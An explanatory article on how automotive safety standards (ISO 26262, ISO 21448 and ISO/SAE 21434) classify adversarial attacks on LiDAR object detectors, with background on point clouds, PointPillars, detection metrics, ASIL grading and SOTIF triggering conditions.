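# How vehicle safety standards classify adversarial attacks on LiDAR perception

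## LiDAR detection and the standards that govern its safety

Driverless cars use LiDAR (light detection and ranging), which measures distance with laser light, to locate the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around them. A machine-learning model called the detector turns the measurements into labelled three-dimensional boxes, one for each object it recognises, and the car uses those boxes to plan its path and speed. Security researchers have shown that a small, deliberate change to the measurements, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a detector miss a car or report one that does not exist.

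Three international standards cover dangerous behaviour in a vehicle's electronics: one for faults, one for the limits of a system that works as built, and one for attacks. An adversarial perturbation comes from an attacker but exploits a limit of the detector, and the result looks much like a malfunction from the outside. Which standard should cover it is therefore debatable, and depends on details of how the sensor and the detector work.

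### From laser pulse to point cloud

A LiDAR consists of a laser rangefinder and a mechanism that steers the beam, as *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes it. The most common type, according to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), is direct time-of-flight: the sensor fires a short pulse, waits for the echo and measures the delay. In the notation of *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), the pulse leaves at time $\tau_0$ and the echo arrives at $\tau_1$. The light covers the distance twice, so with $c$ for the speed of light

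$$d = \frac{c\,(\tau_1 - \tau_0)}{2}.$$

A LiDAR pulse takes about 133 nanoseconds to travel to a car 20 metres away and back. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

The sensor also records the direction of each laser pulse and the strength of its echo. Direction and distance give a location, so each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity. The points from one scene form a point cloud, which engineers call a frame. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes a Volkswagen estate car fitted with a rotating sensor that has 64 vertically stacked beams, turns ten times a second and returns about 120,000 points per turn.

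Those points are evenly spaced in angle, so the gaps between them widen with distance. At that sensor's horizontal resolution of 0.09 degrees, neighbouring points are 1.6 centimetres apart on a surface 10 metres away and nearly 8 centimetres apart at 50 metres. The vertical gaps widen in the same proportion, so a car five times as far away returns roughly one twenty-fifth as many points. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, counted up to 12,000 points on an object 3 metres from their sensor and no more than about 100 on one at 80 metres.

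Occlusion also reduces the number of points a car returns. Each laser ray stops at the nearest solid surface, so a car parked behind a van returns points only from the parts the van leaves exposed. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports around 2,000 points for a fully visible car 5 to 8 metres ahead, but only 38 for one partly hidden car that it illustrates. A detector that required many points before reporting a car would therefore miss most distant traffic and much of the nearby traffic.

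### From points to boxes

Convolutional networks, the standard tool for recognising objects in pictures, slide small filters across a regular grid of pixels. A LiDAR point cloud has no such grid, and most of the space it covers is empty. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector of the same name, built at the driverless-car company nuTonomy, that gets around this by turning the cloud into something like a picture seen from above. Researchers still run tests on the detector, and Autoware, an open platform for driverless vehicles, adopted it.

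The software first divides the ground into 16-centimetre squares and groups all the points above each square into a vertical column, or pillar. In a typical frame, about 97 per cent of the pillars are empty. The software handles at most 12,000 pillars and at most 100 points in each, and takes a random sample if either limit is exceeded.

Next it describes each pillar with features, which are numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. Every point starts with its coordinates and intensity. The program adds the point's offset from the average position of the points in its pillar (three numbers) and from the pillar's centre (two more). A small neural network converts these nine numbers into 64 features per point, and for each feature the program keeps the largest value among the pillar's points. Because of this last step, a single point added by an attacker can set the value of a feature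 for the whole pillar, however many ordinary points surround it. The added point also shifts the pillar's average position, which changes the description of every other point in the pillar.

The program then puts each pillar's 64 numbers back at its location on the ground, producing a "pseudo-image" with 64 channels instead of a photograph's three. A convolutional network processes this image at several scales, so what it computes for each spot also depends on the surroundings.

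The final stage starts from template boxes, called anchors, laid out across the map. For cars, these are 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high, in two orientations. For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a car, along with corrections to the anchor's position, size and heading. Lang and colleagues trained the network on recorded frames in which people had drawn the correct boxes. Several anchors usually respond to the same car, so when boxes overlap heavily, the software keeps only the one with the highest score.

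The detector also discards every box whose score falls below a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more real cars but also lets through more boxes with nothing in them. With a threshold of 0.3, the path planner receives the box for a car that scores 0.31 but not for one that scores 0.29. An attacker can therefore hide a car by pushing its score below the threshold, without erasing its points.

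The detector outputs a box covering the whole car, although the sensor has seen only the sides facing it. It fills in the rest based on its training. Sun and colleagues point out that the detector does this from the car's own points, taking little account of whether an object in front would explain the missing ones. They found the same behavior in three detectors of different design: PointPillars; PointRCNN, which works on individual points without grouping them; and the detector in Apollo 5.0, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, which uses hand-written rules to project the point cloud onto a flat map.

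### Datasets and measures

Nearly everything known about these detectors comes from recorded drives, mainly those in the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI in daylight in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, over five days in September and October 2011. Its object detection benchmark has 7,481 training frames and 7,518 test frames, and researchers commonly split the training frames again to check their own results. nuScenes is larger and more varied. Caesar and colleagues recorded a thousand 20-second scenes in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam LiDAR, six cameras and five radars. About a fifth of the annotated frames were recorded in rain and about an eighth at night.

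To score a detector on such data, one has to decide when a predicted box counts as having found an annotated car. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. KITTI requires more than 0.7 for cars, so a box of exactly the right size and heading fails once it sits about 70 centimetres too far forward or back, or 28 centimetres to one side. A "miss" in a KITTI table can therefore be a car that the detector found but placed badly. For a vehicle deciding whether to brake, that is very different from not finding the car at all. The nuScenes benchmark instead uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground, with limits from half a metre to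 four metres.

Recall is the share of annotated objects that a detection matches, and precision is the share of detections that match an annotated object. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, so benchmarks summarise the trade-off in a single figure, average precision. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the KITTI benchmark's page, also defines three difficulty levels for cars based on how much of each car is visible. In bird's-eye view, PointPillars reached an average precision of 88 per cent on the easy cars and 80 per cent on the hard ones.

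Recall varies widely between datasets. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) trained groups of four PointPillars networks and kept a detection only if at least three agreed on it. At an IoU of 0.5, their detections matched 86 per cent of the annotated cars in the KITTI validation frames and 40 per cent of those in nuScenes. The nuScenes figure may be low partly because the annotators marked objects touched by as few as one LiDAR or radar point, and Patel and Jung did not filter objects by distance or visibility. They also stopped the nuScenes training about halfway through its usual schedule. Even so, an unattacked detector misses many cars, which matters when interpreting any claim about attacks.

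Studies report the effectiveness of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of targeted objects for which the attack has its intended effect. Sun and colleagues, who made detectors report cars that were not there, counted a success whenever a car appeared at the chosen spot with a score above the detector's default threshold. They then divided the number of successes by the number of point clouds they had tried. An attack that hides cars succeeds when a car goes undetected. Its success rate should be reported alongside the share of the same cars that the detector misses without an attack, because a hiding rate of 60 per cent would mean little if the detector already missed half of them.

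### Three voluntary standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. On its *Standards* page, ISO describes a standard as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something", agreed among experts. In its guidance to the committees that draft standards, ISO (2019) notes that standards are voluntary and that legislation, which is mandatory, takes precedence over them.

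In practice, the choice is often less free than that. Governments and purchasers refer to ISO standards in their mandatory requirements, as IEEE's *ISO standards* explains. A carmaker can also write a standard into its contracts with suppliers. *ISO/SAE 21434:2021*, from the certification company TÜV NORD, presents that standard as a way to demonstrate compliance with a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, and mentions that carmakers use it to select key suppliers.

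Three standards bear on a detector that fails to report a car:

- ISO 26262, from 2011 and revised in 2018, concerns functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems cause.
- ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) issued after a preliminary version in 2019, concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance.
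- ISO/SAE 21434, or ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a joint product of ISO and the engineering association SAE International, sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning.

The British Standards Institution's catalogue entry for ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), lists the standard as current but under review, so its wording may change.

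### One missed car, five causes

Suppose a driverless car is moving slowly along a city street, and another car is stopped close ahead in the same lane, with nothing between them. The detector outputs no bounding box for the stopped car, so the planner treats the road as clear and the driverless car rear-ends the stopped one.

Most driverless cars also have cameras and often radar, which might have caught the mistake. We assume here that they did not, or that the software prioritised the LiDAR data. That priority is plausible because LiDAR measures distance more accurately and with higher resolution than cameras or millimetre-wave radar, according to *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025).

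Investigators could trace the missing box to any of these causes:

1. A circuit in the LiDAR's receiver has failed, and the sensor no longer registers echoes from straight ahead.
2. A programming error in the software between sensor and detector deletes valid points.
3. A passing lorry has thrown up heavy spray, and the droplets scatter so much of the laser light that few echoes come back from the stationary car.
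4. Someone at the roadside is firing laser pulses into the sensor, with a timing that makes it mistake them for its own echoes, and the points it records no longer show the car where it is.
5. Someone has placed an object on or beside the stationary car, with a shape and position chosen to bring the detector's score for the car below the threshold. The sensor measures both the object and the car correctly.

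In all five cases, the planner receives a list of boxes with one missing and the same collision follows, but the engineering needed to prevent it depends on the cause. A spare circuit does nothing about spray, and more training data from wet roads may do nothing about a laser. A manufacturer therefore has to know in advance which of the three standards covers each cause, which process is supposed to find it, who carries out that process, and how much work is enough.

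## Faults and malfunctions in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to road vehicles. Engineers apply it to an *item*, which is a system or combination of systems that carries out a function of the whole vehicle. For the driverless car that hit a stopped one, the item would be the automated driving function, from the LiDAR through the detector and planner to the brakes. Any distinct part of the item, down to a single circuit or software unit, is an *element*.

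### Fault, error, failure

ISO 26262 defines a *fault* as an abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail. An *error* is a discrepancy between a value the system computes or measures and the true or specified value. A *failure* is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect.

The break in the receiver circuit is the fault. It leaves a gap in the point cloud where the stopped car should be, which is an error, and the LiDAR no longer functions as intended, which is a failure. As a result, the car does not brake. At the level of the whole vehicle, this is *malfunctioning behaviour*, defined as "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent". A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by such behaviour.

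The vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) includes both random hardware failures and systematic failures in the scope of functional safety. A random hardware failure, such as a solder joint cracking, occurs at an unpredictable time but follows a probability distribution across many components, so engineers can give it a rate. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis program, expresses this rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours. If a receiver circuit had a rate of 100 FIT, a fleet of a million cars that each drove 400 hours a year would have about 40 such failures annually.

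A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or manufacture, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. One example is the programming error that deletes valid points, which is present in every car with that software. Although a second receiver protects against a broken circuit, a second computer running the same code would delete the same points. Only a design change can remove a systematic failure, so much of ISO 26262 concerns how engineers specify, write, review and test the design.

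### Grading a hazard

Hazard analysis and risk assessment comes early in a project, before the engineers have designed the circuits or the code. They work out how the item could malfunction and pair each hazard with a driving situation, which gives a hazardous event. They then rate each event on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out as follows:

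- Severity (S) is the injury to expect: none (S0), light or moderate (S1), severe but probably survivable (S2), or life-threatening with survival uncertain (S3).
- Exposure (E) is the probability of being in the driving situation, from very low (E1) to high (E4).
- Controllability (C) runs from events that people can generally control (C0) to those that they can control only with difficulty or not at all (C3). The people who count include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver.

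Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Below A comes QM, for quality management, which means that ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements to a company's normal quality processes. The table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce has 36 combinations, leaving out S0 and C0, and it reduces to a sum:

$$S + E + C = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{ASIL D} \\ 9 & \text{ASIL C} \\ 8 & \text{ASIL B} \\ 7 & \text{ASIL A} \\ \le 6 & \text{QM} \end{cases}$$

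Exactly half of the combinations come out as QM, and only one as ASIL D.

The collision with the stopped car happened at low speed, so its occupants would probably have had light injuries (S1). Stopped cars are common in a city (E4). Nobody was driving, and the people in the stopped car could hardly have got out of the way (C3). Together, these ratings give ASIL B. But the same malfunction could occur on a main road at 70 kilometres an hour, where the occupants might die, and the engineers have to grade that event too.

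| Hazardous event | Classes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car at 70 km/h does not brake for a stopped car | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D |
| The same, on roads where stopped cars are less common | S3, E3, C3 | ASIL C |
| The same, with a driver who can normally brake in time | S3, E4, C2 | ASIL C |
| The same, at a speed where the injuries are severe but survivable | S2, E4, C3 | ASIL C |
| The same, at a crawl | S1, E4, C3 | ASIL B |

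Choosing the classes takes judgement, and two manufacturers can reasonably disagree about one.

Exposure measures how often the vehicle encounters a situation, in this case a stopped car in its lane. It does not measure how often circuits break or how many attackers there are. An engineer who entered E1 because they thought attacks on LiDAR were very rare would be misusing the scale, and would lower the grade from D to A. The grade applies to the hazard, so it stays the same whatever caused the system to miss the stopped car. ISO/SAE 21434 has a separate rating for how easily someone could carry out an attack.

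For each hazardous event, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "The vehicle shall brake in time for a stationary vehicle in its lane." The goal inherits the event's ASIL. If one goal covers several similar events, it takes the highest ASIL among them, here ASIL D. The engineers then derive requirements for the elements from the goal, such as a self-test that reports a dead receiver. They can also divide a requirement between redundant elements, such as a LiDAR and a radar, and develop each to a lower ASIL if the two are sufficiently independent. The ASIL determines how rigorous the work has to be. At ASIL A, for example, colleagues can check a design in an informal walkthrough, while the higher levels call for formal inspections.

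### A miss without a fault

Even if every circuit works and the code does what its programmers intended, the stopped car's score can fall just below the threshold, so that the detector outputs no box. Patel and Jung's results on nuScenes showed that such misses are ordinary.

Taken literally, the definitions could cover a detector that overlooks cars. Its output differs from the truth, which makes it an error. The definition of malfunctioning behaviour also includes "unintended behaviour", with no mention of a fault, and overlooking cars is unintended. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about pedestrians in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They add that engineers outside the car industry treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety.

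The scope of Part 3 of ISO 26262, which contains the hazard analysis, excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, which is how well they do their job when they work as designed (ISO, 2018). The reason, according to the introduction to ISO 21448, is that work under ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and looks for faults that make the system deviate from it.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the consequence with potholes. If the item definition requires the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, engineers will analyse what happens when it fails to do so. If the definition has no such requirement, they will find no malfunction involving potholes and derive no safety requirement about them. Similarly, they would find no malfunction in a detector that misses dark cars at 60 metres if its specification never mentioned dark cars.

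### Whether a weak detector has a systematic fault

A detector's developer might object that its weaknesses are development mistakes like any other. They come from the choice of training frames, the network design or the detection threshold, and every car with that software has them. The same point cloud will cause the same missed detection again, except where PointPillars randomly samples crowded frames, and only a design change will fix it. Systematic faults have all of these properties. On this view, an adversarial perturbation is an input that exposes a bug, much as an odd file name can crash a badly written program, and ISO 26262 should apply in full, at ASIL D.

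In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO concedes, "One could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults". Functional insufficiencies are that standard's term for gaps in a specification and limits in performance. ISO explains that they need their own measures, which complement those in ISO 26262. This is a practical argument for having two standards, but it leaves open whether a detector's weakness is a systematic fault. A manufacturer could fairly ask why a different remedy should put the weakness in a different category.

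A better reason is that a specification can realistically demand correct code, but not perception that never errs. A programmer can state what the point-deleting code should have done, find the wrong line and correct it. Werling and colleagues contrast this with a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre in the direction of travel. No current perception system meets that requirement every time. Intensive testing will always find violations, which engineers can make rarer but not eliminate.

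If a manufacturer requires the detector to report every car within 50 metres, each miss is a deviation and counts as evidence of a systematic fault. ISO 26262 obliges the manufacturer to resolve that fault, but nobody knows how. If the requirement is instead to report 99 per cent of cars, a single miss is within specification and the detector has no fault, even when the miss leads to a collision. In that case the 99 per cent requirement itself needs examining, but ISO 26262 assumes that it is adequate.

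The objection does hold for some problems in a learned model. If a script had shifted the annotated boxes by half a metre before training, or the car's software fed PointPillars its nine numbers per point in the wrong order, there would be a definite mistake to find and correct, and an attacker might well use it. The neglect of occlusion that Sun and colleagues exploited seems different. Detectors with quite different designs shared it, which suggests a limit of the methods more than one team's mistake.

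### Sensor noise and the cost of two frameworks

Werling and colleagues accept that faults and performance limits need different measures, but they think separate frameworks handle the overlap badly. They have practical experience of the problem, and their paper describes the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system. The system went through regulatory approval and lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

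Werling and colleagues mainly object that ISO 26262 requires engineers to resolve every error they identify, while a perception system always has some uncertainty left. The standard allows a probability only for random hardware failures. ISO 21448 does not solve this problem, because engineers still have to validate their safety concept under ISO 26262. Werling and colleagues could not determine how to do that for a noisy sensor with the measures in ISO 26262. Keeping two sets of documents consistent also created extra work for them.

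The split between faults and inadequate performance causes less trouble when a driver is supervising. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limit on steering force can prevent a violent swerve. The limiter needs no perception, so engineers can build it to ASIL D. They rely on the driver to correct gentle drifting, and use road tests to show that it happens rarely enough, perhaps once in a thousand hours. A driverless car has no driver to fall back on, and a limiter cannot detect whether the lane ahead is clear. The car's detector therefore has to be free of faults and also perform well enough.

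As an alternative, Werling and colleagues put a probability on every source of failure, whether it is a fault or a limit in performance. In one simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors (camera, LiDAR and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. From this the authors estimate miss probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that the vote fails is

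$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The estimate holds for encounters like those in the sample, but an attacker does not pick encounters at random. If the LiDAR is the sensor with one miss, and an attacker can make it miss every time, then $p_2 = 1$ and the chance that the vote fails rises to about 0.4 per cent, about 360 times the original 1.1 in 100,000. The car would still brake in 996 cases out of 1,000, which is a good argument for redundant sensors. But the original estimate would no longer apply, and to replace it the engineers would need to know how often attacks occur.

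### Hazards below ASIL A

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm object that companies tend to treat a QM rating as proof that a component cannot cause harm, and so exclude it from further safety analysis. Their counterexample is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

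They rate this event S2, E2 and C2, reasoning that the driver remains responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. These ratings sum to 6, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448, they again rate the event S2 and C2, but that standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with both ratings above zero. They trace a possible cause to something the model had failed to learn, and conclude that every AI perception component needs an analysis under ISO 21448, whatever its ASIL.

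The example is illustrative, with no measurements behind it, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk would be too high. The general point is still sound because it follows from the grading table. An event that could kill someone can be rated QM if the situation is rare enough and a driver can normally cope (S3, E1, C2).

Nobody can take over in a driverless car, so controllability is C3, and a hazard can be rated QM only in rare situations with light or survivable injuries. A detector that has to find stopped cars will get a high ASIL unless redundancy lowers it. But the work required for ASIL D, such as formal inspections and hardware self-tests, does little to reduce the number of cars the detector misses.

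### What ISO 26262 requires on cybersecurity

ISO lists references to cybersecurity among the main changes in the second edition of ISO 26262, but these references are modest. In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, Ward (2019) summarised them for a mailing list of safety engineers. Under safety culture, a company has to consider effective communication channels between functional safety and related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. An annex in Part 2 describes points at which the safety and cybersecurity teams might exchange information, from management and concept through development to the period after production starts. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The software part also mentions aligning the development processes for safety and security.

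Ward was replying to Martyn Thomas, who had assumed that a duty to consider security must mean including it in the hazard analysis and reducing any security risk that threatens safety. Nothing in Ward's list requires that much. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher similarly criticise ISO 26262 for neither integrating security with safety nor addressing the possible dangerous consequences of an attack.

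A third edition may change this. The revision of Part 2 began in October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute. The guidelines in Part 10 have reached the stage of a draft international standard, and ISO's catalogue entry for the draft, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, lists a twelve-week ballot that opened on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope still covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from a safety-testing company, gave 2027 as the earliest likely publication year and listed artificial intelligence among the subjects that needed updating.

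### Attacks from outside the vehicle

It makes more sense to treat a fault as an abnormal condition inside the item, even if its cause is outside. The definition does not specify where the condition has to be, but if it could be anywhere, fog or a child running into the road would be a fault as much as a roadside laser, and the word would mean little more than "cause of an accident".

ISO 26262 can cover external causes, but deliberate attacks fall under a different standard. The ISO 26262 vocabulary defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements from a single root cause, which can be internal or external to them. For example, a voltage spike could disable two computers at once. A table in ISO 21448 that assigns causes of hazardous events to standards places electromagnetic interference and weather partly under ISO 26262, but lists attacks that exploit a vehicle's security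 vulnerabilities under ISO/SAE 21434 alone.

The division between accidental interference and deliberate attack is awkward for the laser attack. The attacker's pulses make the LiDAR record false distances, and stray pulses from another car's LiDAR might do the same. An engineer who examined only the recorded points might be unable to tell the cause. A check that rejects implausible echoes could protect against both, and a manufacturer could justify it under ISO 26262 as a defence against interference. But an analysis of accidental interference does not show that the check would stop an attacker who times the pulses to get past it.

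An object placed beside the stopped car causes no false measurement, and the first error is in the score that the detector computes. Any fault in the item must therefore be the detector's own weakness, which ISO's committee assigned to ISO 21448.

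## Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers weaknesses such as a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and its poor handling of variations in sensor input. ISO says these two are particularly relevant to machine learning. Most of the standard is about finding such weaknesses and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From triggering condition to harm

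ISO describes accidents of this kind as a chain of causes. For the stopped car behind a curtain of spray, the chain would be:

1. A *triggering condition*, which is a specific condition of a driving scenario, starts the chain. Here, a lorry has thrown up heavy spray.
2. The spray activates a *functional insufficiency*. The LiDAR measures poorly through droplets, and the detector cannot recognise a car from the few points that remain.
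3. The detector then has an *output insufficiency*: its list of boxes leaves out the stopped car.
4. This contributes to *hazardous behaviour* of the vehicle, which carries on without braking.
5. The behaviour creates a *hazard*, because the car could now hit something.
6. *Harm* follows if there is a stopped car in the lane and nobody gains control of the situation in time.

ISO 21448 takes its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". The two standards therefore treat how hazards lead to harm in much the same way, but cover different causes.

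In ISO's example, a car's automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led it to misidentify the sign. ISO does not specify that circumstance, which could be the sign's position just over the crest of a hill or an unusually reflective surface. Engineers have to identify it, since the system presumably passes thousands of other signs without braking.

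Some conditions appear twice in the chain. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself, along with whatever made it hard to detect. The stopped car is therefore part of what the detector fails on and also what makes the failure dangerous. An obstacle's colour can affect the detector but not the danger of failing to brake, while a slippery road affects only the danger.

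### Two kinds of insufficiency

In ISO 21448, a gap in the specification is an *insufficiency of specification*. One example is a cruise control that follows too closely because its specification of following distance is incomplete. A limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's short range or a detector's low accuracy, is a *performance insufficiency*.

ISO 21448 distinguishes a performance insufficiency from the triggering condition that exposes it. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) describes a LiDAR-equipped car on a country road with patches of fog. The triggering condition is fog that adds noise to the point cloud, and one performance insufficiency is a shortage of foggy examples in the training data. The manufacturer can collect more of these examples or prevent the car from driving itself in fog.

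ISO 21448 also distinguishes insufficiencies by whether they are dangerous on their own. If the car brakes only for boxes from the LiDAR detector, the detector's weakness in spray is a *single-point* functional insufficiency. If the radar can also make the car brake, a collision requires a weakness in the radar as well, and the detector's weakness is a *multiple-point* one. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces a passage of the standard under which manufacturers can reduce their validation targets, and so the amount of testing, for multiple-point insufficiencies, subject to considerations of independence. A manufacturer could not justify much of a reduction if both sensors fail in the same spray.

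### When a miss becomes hazardous

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. The definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term, so defining it through them would be circular. Putze and colleagues suggest starting from harm instead. A hazard would be any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour would be behaviour that can lead to a hazard. They stress that this includes omissions, such as not braking. ISO started a working-draft study for a new edition in July 2026, which is an opportunity to add a definition.

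Even with a definition, engineers have to decide how bad an error must be before it counts. If a LiDAR turns ten times a second, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres between point clouds. If the detector misses the stopped car once and finds it on the next turn, slightly harder braking makes up for the delay. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time the detector misses an obstacle during an approach. An attack's success rate on single frames does not by itself show how often the car would fail to brake.

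The likelihood of harm depends partly on how often the vehicle meets the triggering condition, which ISO calls *occurrence*. Occurrence is separate from the exposure rating, which ISO 21448 shares with ISO 26262. For example, a city has many stopped cars, but heavy spray at the same moment is much rarer. Putze and colleagues found that occurrence appears in the standard's diagrams and in a note but has no formal definition, and they propose adopting the note's wording.

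### Four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

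Approaching a stopped car on a dry, clear day belongs in area 1 if tests have shown that the vehicle brakes. The same approach through spray belongs in area 2 if engineers have seen the detector fail in those conditions. Approaching a car with a mattress strapped to its roof might belong in area 3, if the detector would miss the car and nobody has thought to test it. The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3.

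For a known hazardous scenario (area 2), engineers can change the system and test it again. They cannot list the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), so they have to search for them and estimate the remaining risk from a sample. Finding a scenario in area 3 moves it to area 2, where it remains hazardous until engineers address it.

### From specification to field monitoring

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work the standard requires. The manufacturer first specifies the function and its *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system should work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers then identify hazardous behaviours and set aside those whose hazards are all harmless or generally controllable. For the rest, they set criteria for acceptable risk.

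Next the engineers look for potential insufficiencies and the conditions that might trigger them. The standard calls an insufficiency or condition "potential" until someone has established that it contributes to hazardous behaviour. If the estimated risk is too high, the engineers modify the function. For spray, they could add a radar or make the car slow down or stop when the LiDAR returns too few points. In a car with a driver, the system could also hand over control. Any such change alters the specification, so the analysis starts again.

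Once the design seems acceptable, the engineers plan their tests, check known hazardous scenarios, and look for unknown ones through simulation and long drives on real roads. They then review the evidence and recommend whether to release the system. Monitoring continues after the sale, because real traffic may produce triggering conditions that nobody anticipated, or show that the estimate of remaining risk was wrong.

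### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An *acceptance criterion* represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It might be a rate, such as at most one accident in a given number of kilometres, but it need not be. For a lane-keeping system that sometimes steers when it should not, ISO suggests comparing the disturbance with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. A *validation target* is a value the manufacturer uses to argue that the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a certain length.

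An annex to the standard works through the case of false emergency braking, and Betschinske and colleagues set out the calculation. The criterion is that the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles together travel $M$ kilometres a year and have $A$ such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A}.$$

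With made-up figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, $B$ is 2 million kilometres. This benchmark is cautious in one respect, since most needless braking does not end in a collision.

To turn the criterion into a test distance, engineers can assume that false braking follows a Poisson distribution, meaning that events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true rate were one per $B$ kilometres, the probability of driving $\tau$ kilometres without any would be $e^{-\tau/B}$. For a clean test drive to rule out that rate at 95 per cent confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05:

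$$\tau \ge -B \ln 0.05 \approx 3B.$$

The test fleet would have to drive 6 million kilometres without a false braking event, which would take a hundred cars about 1,000 hours each at 60 kilometres an hour. Betschinske and colleagues report that the same derivation gives infeasible test distances for more highly automated vehicles. They reviewed ways to reduce the mileage and concluded that none could fully replace road tests.

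A single distance target also hides differences between conditions, since a fleet could meet it while driving mostly in sunshine. Abbaspour and colleagues describe dividing the overall criterion into targets for classes of scenario, each with its own required coverage and statistical confidence. Setting these targets requires a list of the conditions that matter.

### Finding triggering conditions for LiDAR

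Early work tried to produce such lists systematically. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) built an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. One part listed things in the environment that might cause trouble, with properties such as colour, surface material and shape. The other part divided perception into stages, from emitting the laser pulse to classifying the target. They asked what would happen to each stage if a property took its worst plausible value, then ranked the results by likelihood and seriousness.

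Their method distinguishes two ways perception can go wrong. In the first, physical conditions such as fog can spoil the measurements, so the features needed for recognition are missing. In the second, the sensor measures well, but the target looks like its background, is partly hidden or has an unusual shape.

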